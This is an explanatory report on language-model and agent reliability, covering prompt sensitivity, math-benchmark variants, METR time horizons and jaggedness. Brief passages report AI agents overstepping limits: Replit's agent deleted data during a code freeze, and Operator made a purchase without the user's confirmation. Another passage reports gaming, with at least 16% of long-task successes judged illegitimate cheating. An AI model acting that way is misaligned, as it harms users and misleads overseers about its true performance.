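The fragile questions differ from model to model, so developers can't give users a single list of questions to take extra care with. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. Zhang and colleagues also listed the tenth of the questions that were most damaged for each model. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.09, while two random lists would give about 0.05. Each model's own changes were fairly repeatable, so noise doesn't explain the low overlap. When they split a model's runs in half, the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73.

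Ambiguous wording, as judged by three language models, didn't predict which questions stray text would affect. Questions that the model got right on some runs and wrong on others without the stray text tended to be affected more (a correlation of 0.21), but accuracy on them was about as likely to rise as to fall. A user who gets different answers to a repeated question therefore has some reason to expect that stray text will matter, but can't tell whether it will help or hurt.

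Even ten tokens of nonsense (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads) had a noticeable effect. In the worst cases, GPT-5.4's performance kept degrading as the nonsense grew to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's degradation levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. The changes in GPT-5.4's results with ten tokens were almost unrelated to those with 10,000, so a trial with a short prompt is poor evidence of how a model will answer the same question at the end of a long document.

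Users don't type pages of pseudo-words into a chatbot, so Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random web pages, and chat histories in which it had answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. Both made its answers less stable too, and the chat histories caused the most instability of any kind of text they tried. These histories resemble ordinary use, where people ask one question after another in the same conversation.

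A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee more consistent answers either. Google's Gemma 4 12B comes in a raw version, which predicts text, and a version trained further to act as an assistant. The further training raised its accuracy on MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Part of that rise may only reflect that higher accuracy has more room to fall.

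### School math with new names and numbers

Earlier tests of invariance changed the question itself. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and generated 50 new versions of each. New numbers change the right answer but not the method, so a model's success rate should stay the same, as with the prompt families in Humanity's First Exam.

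Most of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Scores also varied from one set of 100 new questions to another, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The researchers suggested that the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

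The first replies were about statistics. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that scores on 100 questions vary a lot by chance. A model with a true success rate of 80% will usually score between about 72 and 88, so a 12-point spread over 50 sets is not surprising. Testing each model separately, the critique finds that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better.

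The new questions were also harder. In one template, the child has 62 toys in the original question but between 100 and 500 in the new versions, and small models make more mistakes with bigger numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that numbers were larger across the whole dataset. They re-ran 20 of the models, all small and open, and found a significant change in eight. In four of these, the change was no longer significant once they accounted for the larger numbers.

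Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treats each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, and finds nearly all the drops they tested significant. They accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Those assumptions are more reasonable, since a score on 100 questions is itself a rough estimate. Some of the drops may still be real, because a test this small would miss many real drops of five points. The strongest models' scores barely changed. GPT-4o, for example, scored 95% on the original questions and 94.9% on the new versions.

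### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues' other experiment produced much larger drops in accuracy. They added a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

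With clauses like this, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, the best model in the study, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. The statistical objections don't apply here, because the ICLR critique found that all 25 models did significantly worse.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers a different explanation: many such clauses aren't irrelevant. A reader may assume that a math problem mentions five small kiwis for a reason. Apple hadn't released its questions, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 problems. Scores for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell about as much as scores had in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On those, the three models' scores fell by between zero and two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

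If that sorting was fair, most of the original drop came from ambiguity in the questions, since GPT-4o, one of the models in Apple's study, also did well once the ambiguous clauses were gone. A clause that might reasonably change the answer isn't a fair test of invariance.

But the sorting may have been too generous to the models. Language models did it, and they might label a clause ambiguous because it misleads them. GPT-5.5 threw out a clause that gave last month's sale price, for example. In a similar problem from the original study, which asked what a shopper should pay now, o1-preview mistakenly took 10% off because prices had been 10% lower last year. Two models sorted the clauses, and their selections often differed. One kept 12% and the other 36%, though the drop vanished with either selection.

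The replication is good evidence that models from early 2026 can ignore plainly irrelevant remarks in school math, but weaker evidence that they can ignore remarks that only seem relevant. For users, the dispute over reasoning matters less than the risk that a model will use a passing detail in its calculation. It's safer to leave such details out or say that they don't matter.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

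The most extreme swings in accuracy came from an even simpler puzzle. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reported that the leading models of the time often failed, and that changing only the number of siblings could greatly change how often they answered correctly. It did not conclude that the models couldn't reason at all.

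Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) report fuller results in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They ran GPT-4 60 times on each of four versions of the problem with different numbers. It averaged 48% correct, but it was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. On the versions that models usually got wrong, the most common answer was wrong, so taking the majority answer over several runs would not have helped.

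The researchers also asked control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original puzzle and needs the same addition. Models that failed the original puzzle answered the controls well, whatever numbers were used, so they could evidently read the problem and add. But they couldn't reliably count Alice as one of her brother's sisters.

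Reasoning models did better, but their accuracy still varied. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a test of advanced high-school math, but 59% on a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across the friends version and two harder ones, with only small fluctuations. The study tested variations on only one kind of puzzle, which Nezhurina and colleagues name as its main limitation. It shows that a model with a high benchmark score can still have a glaring weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are.

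The newest models in their study date from 2025. Current models almost always get the short logic questions in Humanity's First Exam right, so they would probably solve the puzzle about Alice's brother too. But the puzzle has been public since 2024, so a right answer to it can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out shortly after the puzzle, solved both the original and a copy with Bob in place of Alice nearly every time. Its success rate collapsed on a similar, then unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues deliberately reproduced this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. The model went from getting almost no answers right on that puzzle to getting almost all of them right, but it still failed the version with both children.

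## Reliability of agents on tasks with many steps

An agent can be very good at every step of a task and still be unreliable at the whole task, because a mistake at any step can spoil the result. The puzzle about Alice's brother needs one short answer, but an agent that moves a passenger to another flight has to confirm who the passenger is, find the booking, read the fare rules, pick a new flight and charge the right amount.

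### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *s*, whatever happens on the other steps, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance that it completes all *n* steps is:

chance of success = s^n

This is the formula for pass^k, with steps in place of repeated runs. With a 99% chance of success on each step, the agent completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 70-step task 49% of the time and a 200-step task 13% of the time. The next table shows roughly how many steps it takes for the chance of completing the task to drop to 80% and to 50%.

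| Success rate per step | Steps until 80% | Steps until 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate per step lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of task that the agent has a 50% chance of finishing grows from about 70 steps to about 700, but its score on a test made of short tasks would hardly change.

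### Errors that agents repair and errors that cluster

Agents can often recover from their mistakes. A coding agent that breaks a program usually finds out when it runs the tests, and can then fix it. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step is (1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*), where *s* is the chance that it gets a step right the first time. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs nine mistakes in ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and completes 70 steps 93% of the time instead of 49%. This only works for mistakes that the agent can notice and undo, which rules out errors such as sending an email to the wrong customer.

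Rabanser and colleagues tested how well agents recover from one kind of problem, faults in tool calls. They gave each call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or server error. Most agents did almost as well as they did without the faults. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, this was equally true of hard and easy questions, even though hard questions take more calls and so bring more faults.

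The test was mild, though. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls end in an error that the agent has to handle. A timeout is also easier for an agent to notice than a misread fare rule, which produces no error message.

Failures also cluster. An agent doing 70-step tasks might make no mistakes on nine tasks in ten and get each step of the tenth wrong 10% of the time. Its average error rate per step would be 1%, but it would still complete 90% of its tasks because all its mistakes fall in the other 10%. Whenever the error rate varies between tasks, applying the average rate to every step underestimates how many tasks will succeed.

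Mistakes can lead to further mistakes, which makes recovery harder. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording the instructions had little effect in a customer-service test but clearly lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA. They suggest that an agent with few valid actions can't stray far, while one that slightly misreads an open-ended question may run a completely different web search. They also note that Microsoft capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after users and journalists documented that it invented facts and that its persona became increasingly unstable in long exchanges.

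So the formula is a reason to be cautious about long tasks, but it poorly predicts success on any particular one. Measuring success on whole tasks avoids having to guess how the steps interact.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of this kind are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. Agents then try each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the human times at which its predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

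A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Each task must also be a connected whole, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR's report on the model, as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours early in 2026, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5, which was two and a half months older. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had too few very long tasks to tell the best models apart.

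Since May 2026, METR has warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. It has not published both horizons for every newer model. As of October, it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 without horizons, and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol had no 80% figure (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models did worse where the work needed judgement. When they had to design new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff considered none of the results useful (summarised in Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

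An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, but users can easily take the figure to mean that they can hand over a day and a half of office work. The people METR timed also had little background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced employee. A program could score most of the tasks automatically, but METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

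### Deriving the 80% and 99% horizons

Most users would not accept a 50% failure rate, so they need to know the length of the longest tasks an agent can complete 80% or 99% of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to estimate this. He assumes that an agent's chance of success has a half-life, as a radioactive substance does, so it halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount.

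Suppose the agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human time. This is the step formula again, with minutes as the steps. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

chance of success = 2^(−t / T)

When *t* equals *T*, the chance is one half, and when *t* is twice *T*, it is a quarter. To find the task length for some other success rate *q*, solve for *t*:

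t = T × log₂(1 / q)

For *q* = 0.8 the logarithm is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For *q* = 0.99 it is 0.0145, or about one seventieth. Applied to a 12-hour horizon, the model gives these lengths:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | all of it | 12 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.8 hours |
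| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute |

The drop at the bottom of the table is steep because a 99% success rate allows only one failure in a hundred attempts, and each minute of work adds to the agent's risk of failing.

### How well the half-life model fits

The model correctly predicts that the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, but it understates the gap. From GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the published figure is 25 minutes. The 50% horizon is thus 5.5 times the 80% horizon, while the model predicts about three times. For Claude Opus 4.6, the first published estimates of the 50% and 80% horizons were 14.5 hours and about one hour, a ratio of roughly 14, although a later correction lowered the first to 12 hours.

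Clustering could explain much of this. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half have one of 12 hours, because some tasks suit the agent much better than others. The average success rate then falls to 80% at 14 minutes and to 50% at 76 minutes. The ratio between these times is 5.4, nearly the same as GPT-5's, even though every task follows the half-life model exactly.

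METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success depended only on task length, as in the half-life model, six runs should all have the same result on only 3 to 7% of these tasks, but they did on about two thirds. At least on these tasks, GPT-5 was therefore much more like the patchy model in the earlier example than the erratic one. Someone with a recurring two-hour job can learn much more from trying GPT-5 on it a few times than from knowing that the model's horizon is about two hours.

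However, METR derives the published 80% horizons from a two-parameter curve fitted to all the tasks at once, so results on very long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. An agent that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter (METR, 2026). The ratios of 5.5 and 14 are therefore weaker evidence against the half-life model than they look.

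Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people two minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that took 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. This fits poorly with the half-life model, which predicts that an agent that completes 95% of two-minute tasks will complete only 46% of 30-minute ones. It also means that cutting a half-hour job down to a few minutes may improve an agent's reliability less than users expect.

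Nobody has measured a 99% horizon well enough to check the figure of one seventieth. METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result, much as wrong answer keys do near the top of a benchmark. The estimate also depends heavily on which curve is used. For GPT-5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of two minutes, while a curve of METR's type, drawn through GPT-5's two published horizons, gives about 30 seconds. One seventieth is probably optimistic, because the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is already wider than the half-life model predicts.

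Even the 50% horizons are less exact than they look. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. Cheating, however, inflates the estimates. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

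The trend is better supported. ErnestScribbler's changes moved the doubling time by less than 10%, and Metavert reports METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown very similarly, and expects the same at higher levels. If that is right, the horizon will have to double about six times before a model can complete 99% of the tasks that today's best model completes half the time, or eight times if the steeper estimate for GPT-5 is more accurate. At the recent pace, that would take between two and three years.

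### Twelve measures of reliability

Time horizons describe how often an agent finishes a task, but not whether it would finish the same task again or whether it can detect its own failures. Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and devised twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
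|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, actions and costs over repeated runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. The safety score stands on its own.

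The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The 165 GAIA tasks are questions that may require browsing the web, reading files and writing code. The easiest take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. In τ-bench, the customer-service test, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's policies and changes records in a database. It passes if the database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

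Cleaning up the test raised accuracy considerably and made nearly all the agents look better calibrated, because errors in the answer key had caused some confident, correct solutions to be marked wrong. But the test has only 26 tasks, so each is worth nearly four percentage points, and modest differences between two models on τ-bench may be due to chance.

### What the consistency score rewards

To measure outcome consistency, the team takes the share of successful runs on each task, *p*, and calculates:

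consistency = (2p − 1)²

The result is 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

An earlier draft used a different formula, which had a serious flaw. It overestimated the spread of mixed results, and every task with even one odd run out of five scored zero. An agent that failed once in five runs looked exactly as inconsistent as one that failed twice. Several readers spotted the mistake, and the final version corrects it:

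| Successful runs out of 5 | Draft formula | Final formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that fails a task every time still gets a perfect corrected score. The team did this deliberately to separate consistency from accuracy, and consistent failure is at least easier to plan around. But it means that an agent can lose consistency points by becoming more accurate. If it goes from never solving a task to solving it in two of five runs, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, while its pass@1 rises from 0 to 40%.

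This shows up in the results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a live dashboard for the study, lists all 15 agents. Here are six of them, in order of accuracy:

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
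| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, far above the 0.55 of an agent three times as accurate, because it fails most tasks consistently. For a user deciding whether to hand over a task, pass^k (the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts) is more informative than outcome consistency, because an agent that consistently fails scores low on it.

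Software faults can also distort scores. When the team checked its GAIA setup, it found that a missing component had made agents fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet. Other faults had raised accuracy by letting agents find the correct answers in a file on their own system or on websites that had copied the test. The final version fixes these problems.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

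The study's main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. This remained true when the team added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but reliability improved only a little on τ-bench, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

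Part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from how each is scored. Accuracy can start near zero, but even a weak agent can get a good deal of credit for consistency, by failing the same tasks every time, and for robustness, which only compares its accuracy under difficult conditions with its own normal accuracy. The 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Since weak agents already score fairly high on reliability, one would expect some of the flatness in its line. *New Paper*, the team's post about an earlier draft, calls the findings tentative.

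Even the four most accurate agents on the dashboard are still inconsistent, scoring between 0.81 and 0.87 for outcome consistency. An agent would get such a score if one run in five went differently from the rest on 20 to 30% of its tasks. The dashboard may understate the consistency of the newest agents, because it has no models from the second half of 2026. The best of those models are much more consistent than GPT-5.5 on the short questions of Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam.

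Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. That may be true, but smaller models also fail more tasks outright, and the formula counts those failures as consistent. The team also found that agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The change in order matters little to someone who only wants the right answer, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

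### Agents that don't know which tasks they failed

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its solution from 0 to 100. Calibration, the agreement between these ratings and the actual success rate, has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but most agents remain badly overconfident on τ-bench.

Discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, has not kept up. The score is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On GAIA, discrimination hardly improved overall, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scores only 0.54.

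An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its user knows that about three tasks in ten have gone wrong but not which ones, and so has to check all ten. If the agent were badly calibrated but good at discrimination, it would still tend to report higher confidence on the tasks it solved, and the user could check only the tasks with the lowest confidence. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 discriminated better than chance, and only modestly.

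### Would these tests have predicted real accidents?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of the two incidents described at the start. The Replit deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The researchers say a measure of harm severity would have shown that some of the agent's failures were irreversible, and tests with reworded instructions would have shown whether it kept to the ban on deleting data. For Operator's egg purchase, they point to compliance, the share of tasks on which an agent breaks no rules. Compliance tests check for purchases like this one, made without the user's confirmation. They also say that comparing the agent's actions across runs would have flagged a purchase made without the usual pause.

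The case for compliance testing is convincing, but only for rules that somebody thought to test, in situations similar to the real one. The team did not test Replit's assistant or Operator, and neither of its benchmarks gives an agent control of a company's live code and data. Rare violations are also easy to miss. If an agent breaks a rule at random in one run out of a hundred, it has a 27% chance of completing all 130 runs of the τ-bench test without breaking it. Comparing actions across runs is even weaker evidence, because an agent that always buys things without asking first would look perfectly consistent.

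## Uneven ability across kinds of tasks

In 2025, Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Someone who has watched a model solve hard math problems will probably trust it to read a clock. Newer models may read clocks better, but it is still risky to assume that a high score on one kind of task carries over to another that hasn't been checked.

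Jaggedness is this unevenness in ability across kinds of tasks, compared with the human pattern. The idea is older than language models. In 1988, Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation while low-level perception took far more (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, 2026). This is called Moravec's paradox because people find seeing effortless and reasoning hard.

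In a 2023 paper about an experiment with management consultants, Ethan Mollick and his co-authors later called this unevenness a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about as difficult. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote about "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, and *Phrase*, a post on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, suggests that the paper inspired him. His first example was that leading models could solve complex math problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. He added that in people, many kinds of knowledge and problem solving improve together from birth to adulthood (quoted by Metz in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, 2026).

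### A calculator is jagged but predictable

A calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than any person but can't write a thank-you note. Its abilities are more uneven than any language model's, yet this doesn't mislead users, because they know what a calculator is for and it gives the same answer to the same problem every time.

Jaggedness is therefore separate from inconsistency. The patchy model in the earlier example is consistent, because it always fails the same ten tasks out of a hundred. If people also find those ten the hardest, the model isn't jagged, and a user can guess in advance which tasks not to give it. If the ten look easy, the model is jagged, and the user has to find them by trial.

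In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use the high jump as an analogy. Knowing that an athlete clears any bar up to two metres and fails above that is more useful than knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts, at unknown heights. They argue that, for the same reason, organisations can deploy a weaker but predictable system more easily than a more accurate but unpredictable one.

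Some writers use "jagged" more loosely. For example, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) also applies it to answers that change when the phrasing or formatting of a question changes slightly, which is a failure of invariance.

### Scoring a model against people

Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they work out how far the model's score is from the human average, in human standard deviations:

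z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They then clip the result. With a limit of 3, any z-score above 3 becomes 3 and any below −3 becomes −3, so that one wildly superhuman skill doesn't swamp the rest. The clipped scores make up the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index is their standard deviation over all *N* tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √( ((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N )

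An index of 0 means that the gap between the model and people has the same size and direction on every task. For example, a model that is one standard deviation worse than people at everything has an index of 0.

The worked example uses AIME 2025, a math contest with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The human average is 6.24 problems on AIME 2025, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

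| Model | Math score | Math z | Puzzle score | Puzzle z | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores are 3.01 apart, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's are 1.82 apart, so its index is 0.91. By this measure, Gemini's ability became more even, because it improved more at puzzles than at math.

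### How easily the index moves

Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and leave measuring real models to later research. The example also shows how much the result depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model.

The indexes depend partly on which people set the human baselines. The math baseline comes from contestants, who are strong high-school students, while the puzzle baseline comes from a general sample. If the math baseline also came from a general sample, and the average adult solved one AIME problem with a standard deviation of one, both models' math scores would reach the limit of 3 and their indexes would rise to 2.01 and 1.26.

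The choice of tasks matters at least as much. If Gemini 3 Pro scored two standard deviations below people on a third test, its index would nearly double, from 0.91 to 1.76. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds of task list: cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people use models for. The same model could have a different index on each list.

The tests' maximum scores also limit how much a model can improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 math problems right, so the next model had less room to improve there than on the puzzles. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because a perfect math score is further above the human average than a perfect puzzle score.

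People's abilities are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues compare models with groups instead of individuals. This makes an index of 0 a strange ideal, since hardly anyone is exactly as good at puzzles as at math. If people's scores on the two tests followed a normal distribution and had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 14 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and only about one in 380 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The kind of unevenness may matter more than the amount. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey worries that AI could be uneven in an alien way that institutions are not built to handle.

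Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a single index loses detail. A model that is very good at math and poor at puzzles gets the same index as one with the opposite profile, much as the patchy and erratic models get the same headline score. The profile is more useful than the index to someone deciding which tasks to give a model.

### Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others

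Several statistical studies seem to contradict the idea that models' ability is uneven across tasks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that a single weighted average of the scores accounts for 79.4% of their variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40 to 60% that psychologists typically find in people. By these figures, a model's score on one test predicts its score on another better than a person's does.

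But these studies compare models with each other, while jaggedness describes how their abilities compare with people's. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% at math, and 20%, 30% and 40% at reading clocks. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet every model scores 40 points lower on clocks. Both analyses rescale each benchmark so that its average is zero, which removes from the data any weakness that all the models share.

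Much of the correlation also comes from newer models being better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for half of the variation in the leading factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one dominant factor across 156 models and suggests that common benchmarks may overlap heavily in what they test.

Some differences between models remain. Zhu predicted each model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. Using three factors instead of one made the predictions slightly better with the best-fitting methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A high average is thus decent evidence that one model will beat another on a new test, but much weaker evidence that either will do well on it.

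Prunty and colleagues looked for weaknesses that models share. They had two language models rate how much each of about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks required various mental abilities. They then estimated the levels of six AI systems on eight groups of abilities, based on which questions each system got right or wrong. All six had similar profiles, and were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding and weakest in planning, reasoning about actions and keeping track of objects.

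The sizes of these strengths and weaknesses are uncertain. Accuracy was 45.8% on questions that involve keeping track of objects, clearly below the 56 to 65% for the other groups. But accuracy was almost identical on questions that need factual knowledge (59.0%) and those that need combining information (58.8%), because nearly every question needs both. The method still rates the two abilities far apart, at 5.6 and 3.7 on its logarithmic scale. The researchers also don't assume that a given level means the same thing for different abilities, and they had no human scores for comparison. Comparing systems on one ability is safer than comparing abilities. On planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best system 2.37, so at least one of the shared weaknesses had begun to shrink.

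### Breaking a score down by topic

A simpler way to find weak spots is to report a benchmark's results by topic. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which one model averaged 54% on MATH, a set of contest problems, but its scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%.

Most benchmarks have too few questions per topic for this. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, used AI to write new multiple-choice questions from textbooks, including 970 on 40 topics in machine learning. These are some of the results for three leading models of early 2026:

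| Topic | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss functions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformers and attention | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Clustering | 88% | 71% | 94% |
| Backpropagation and weight initialization | 58% | 84% | 89% |
| Learning automata and formal languages | 58% | 79% | 95% |

GPT-5.4's average of 87% over the 40 topics doesn't show that it misses two in five questions on backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. A student who knew everything about transformers, a type of neural network, would rarely be so weak on how to train one.

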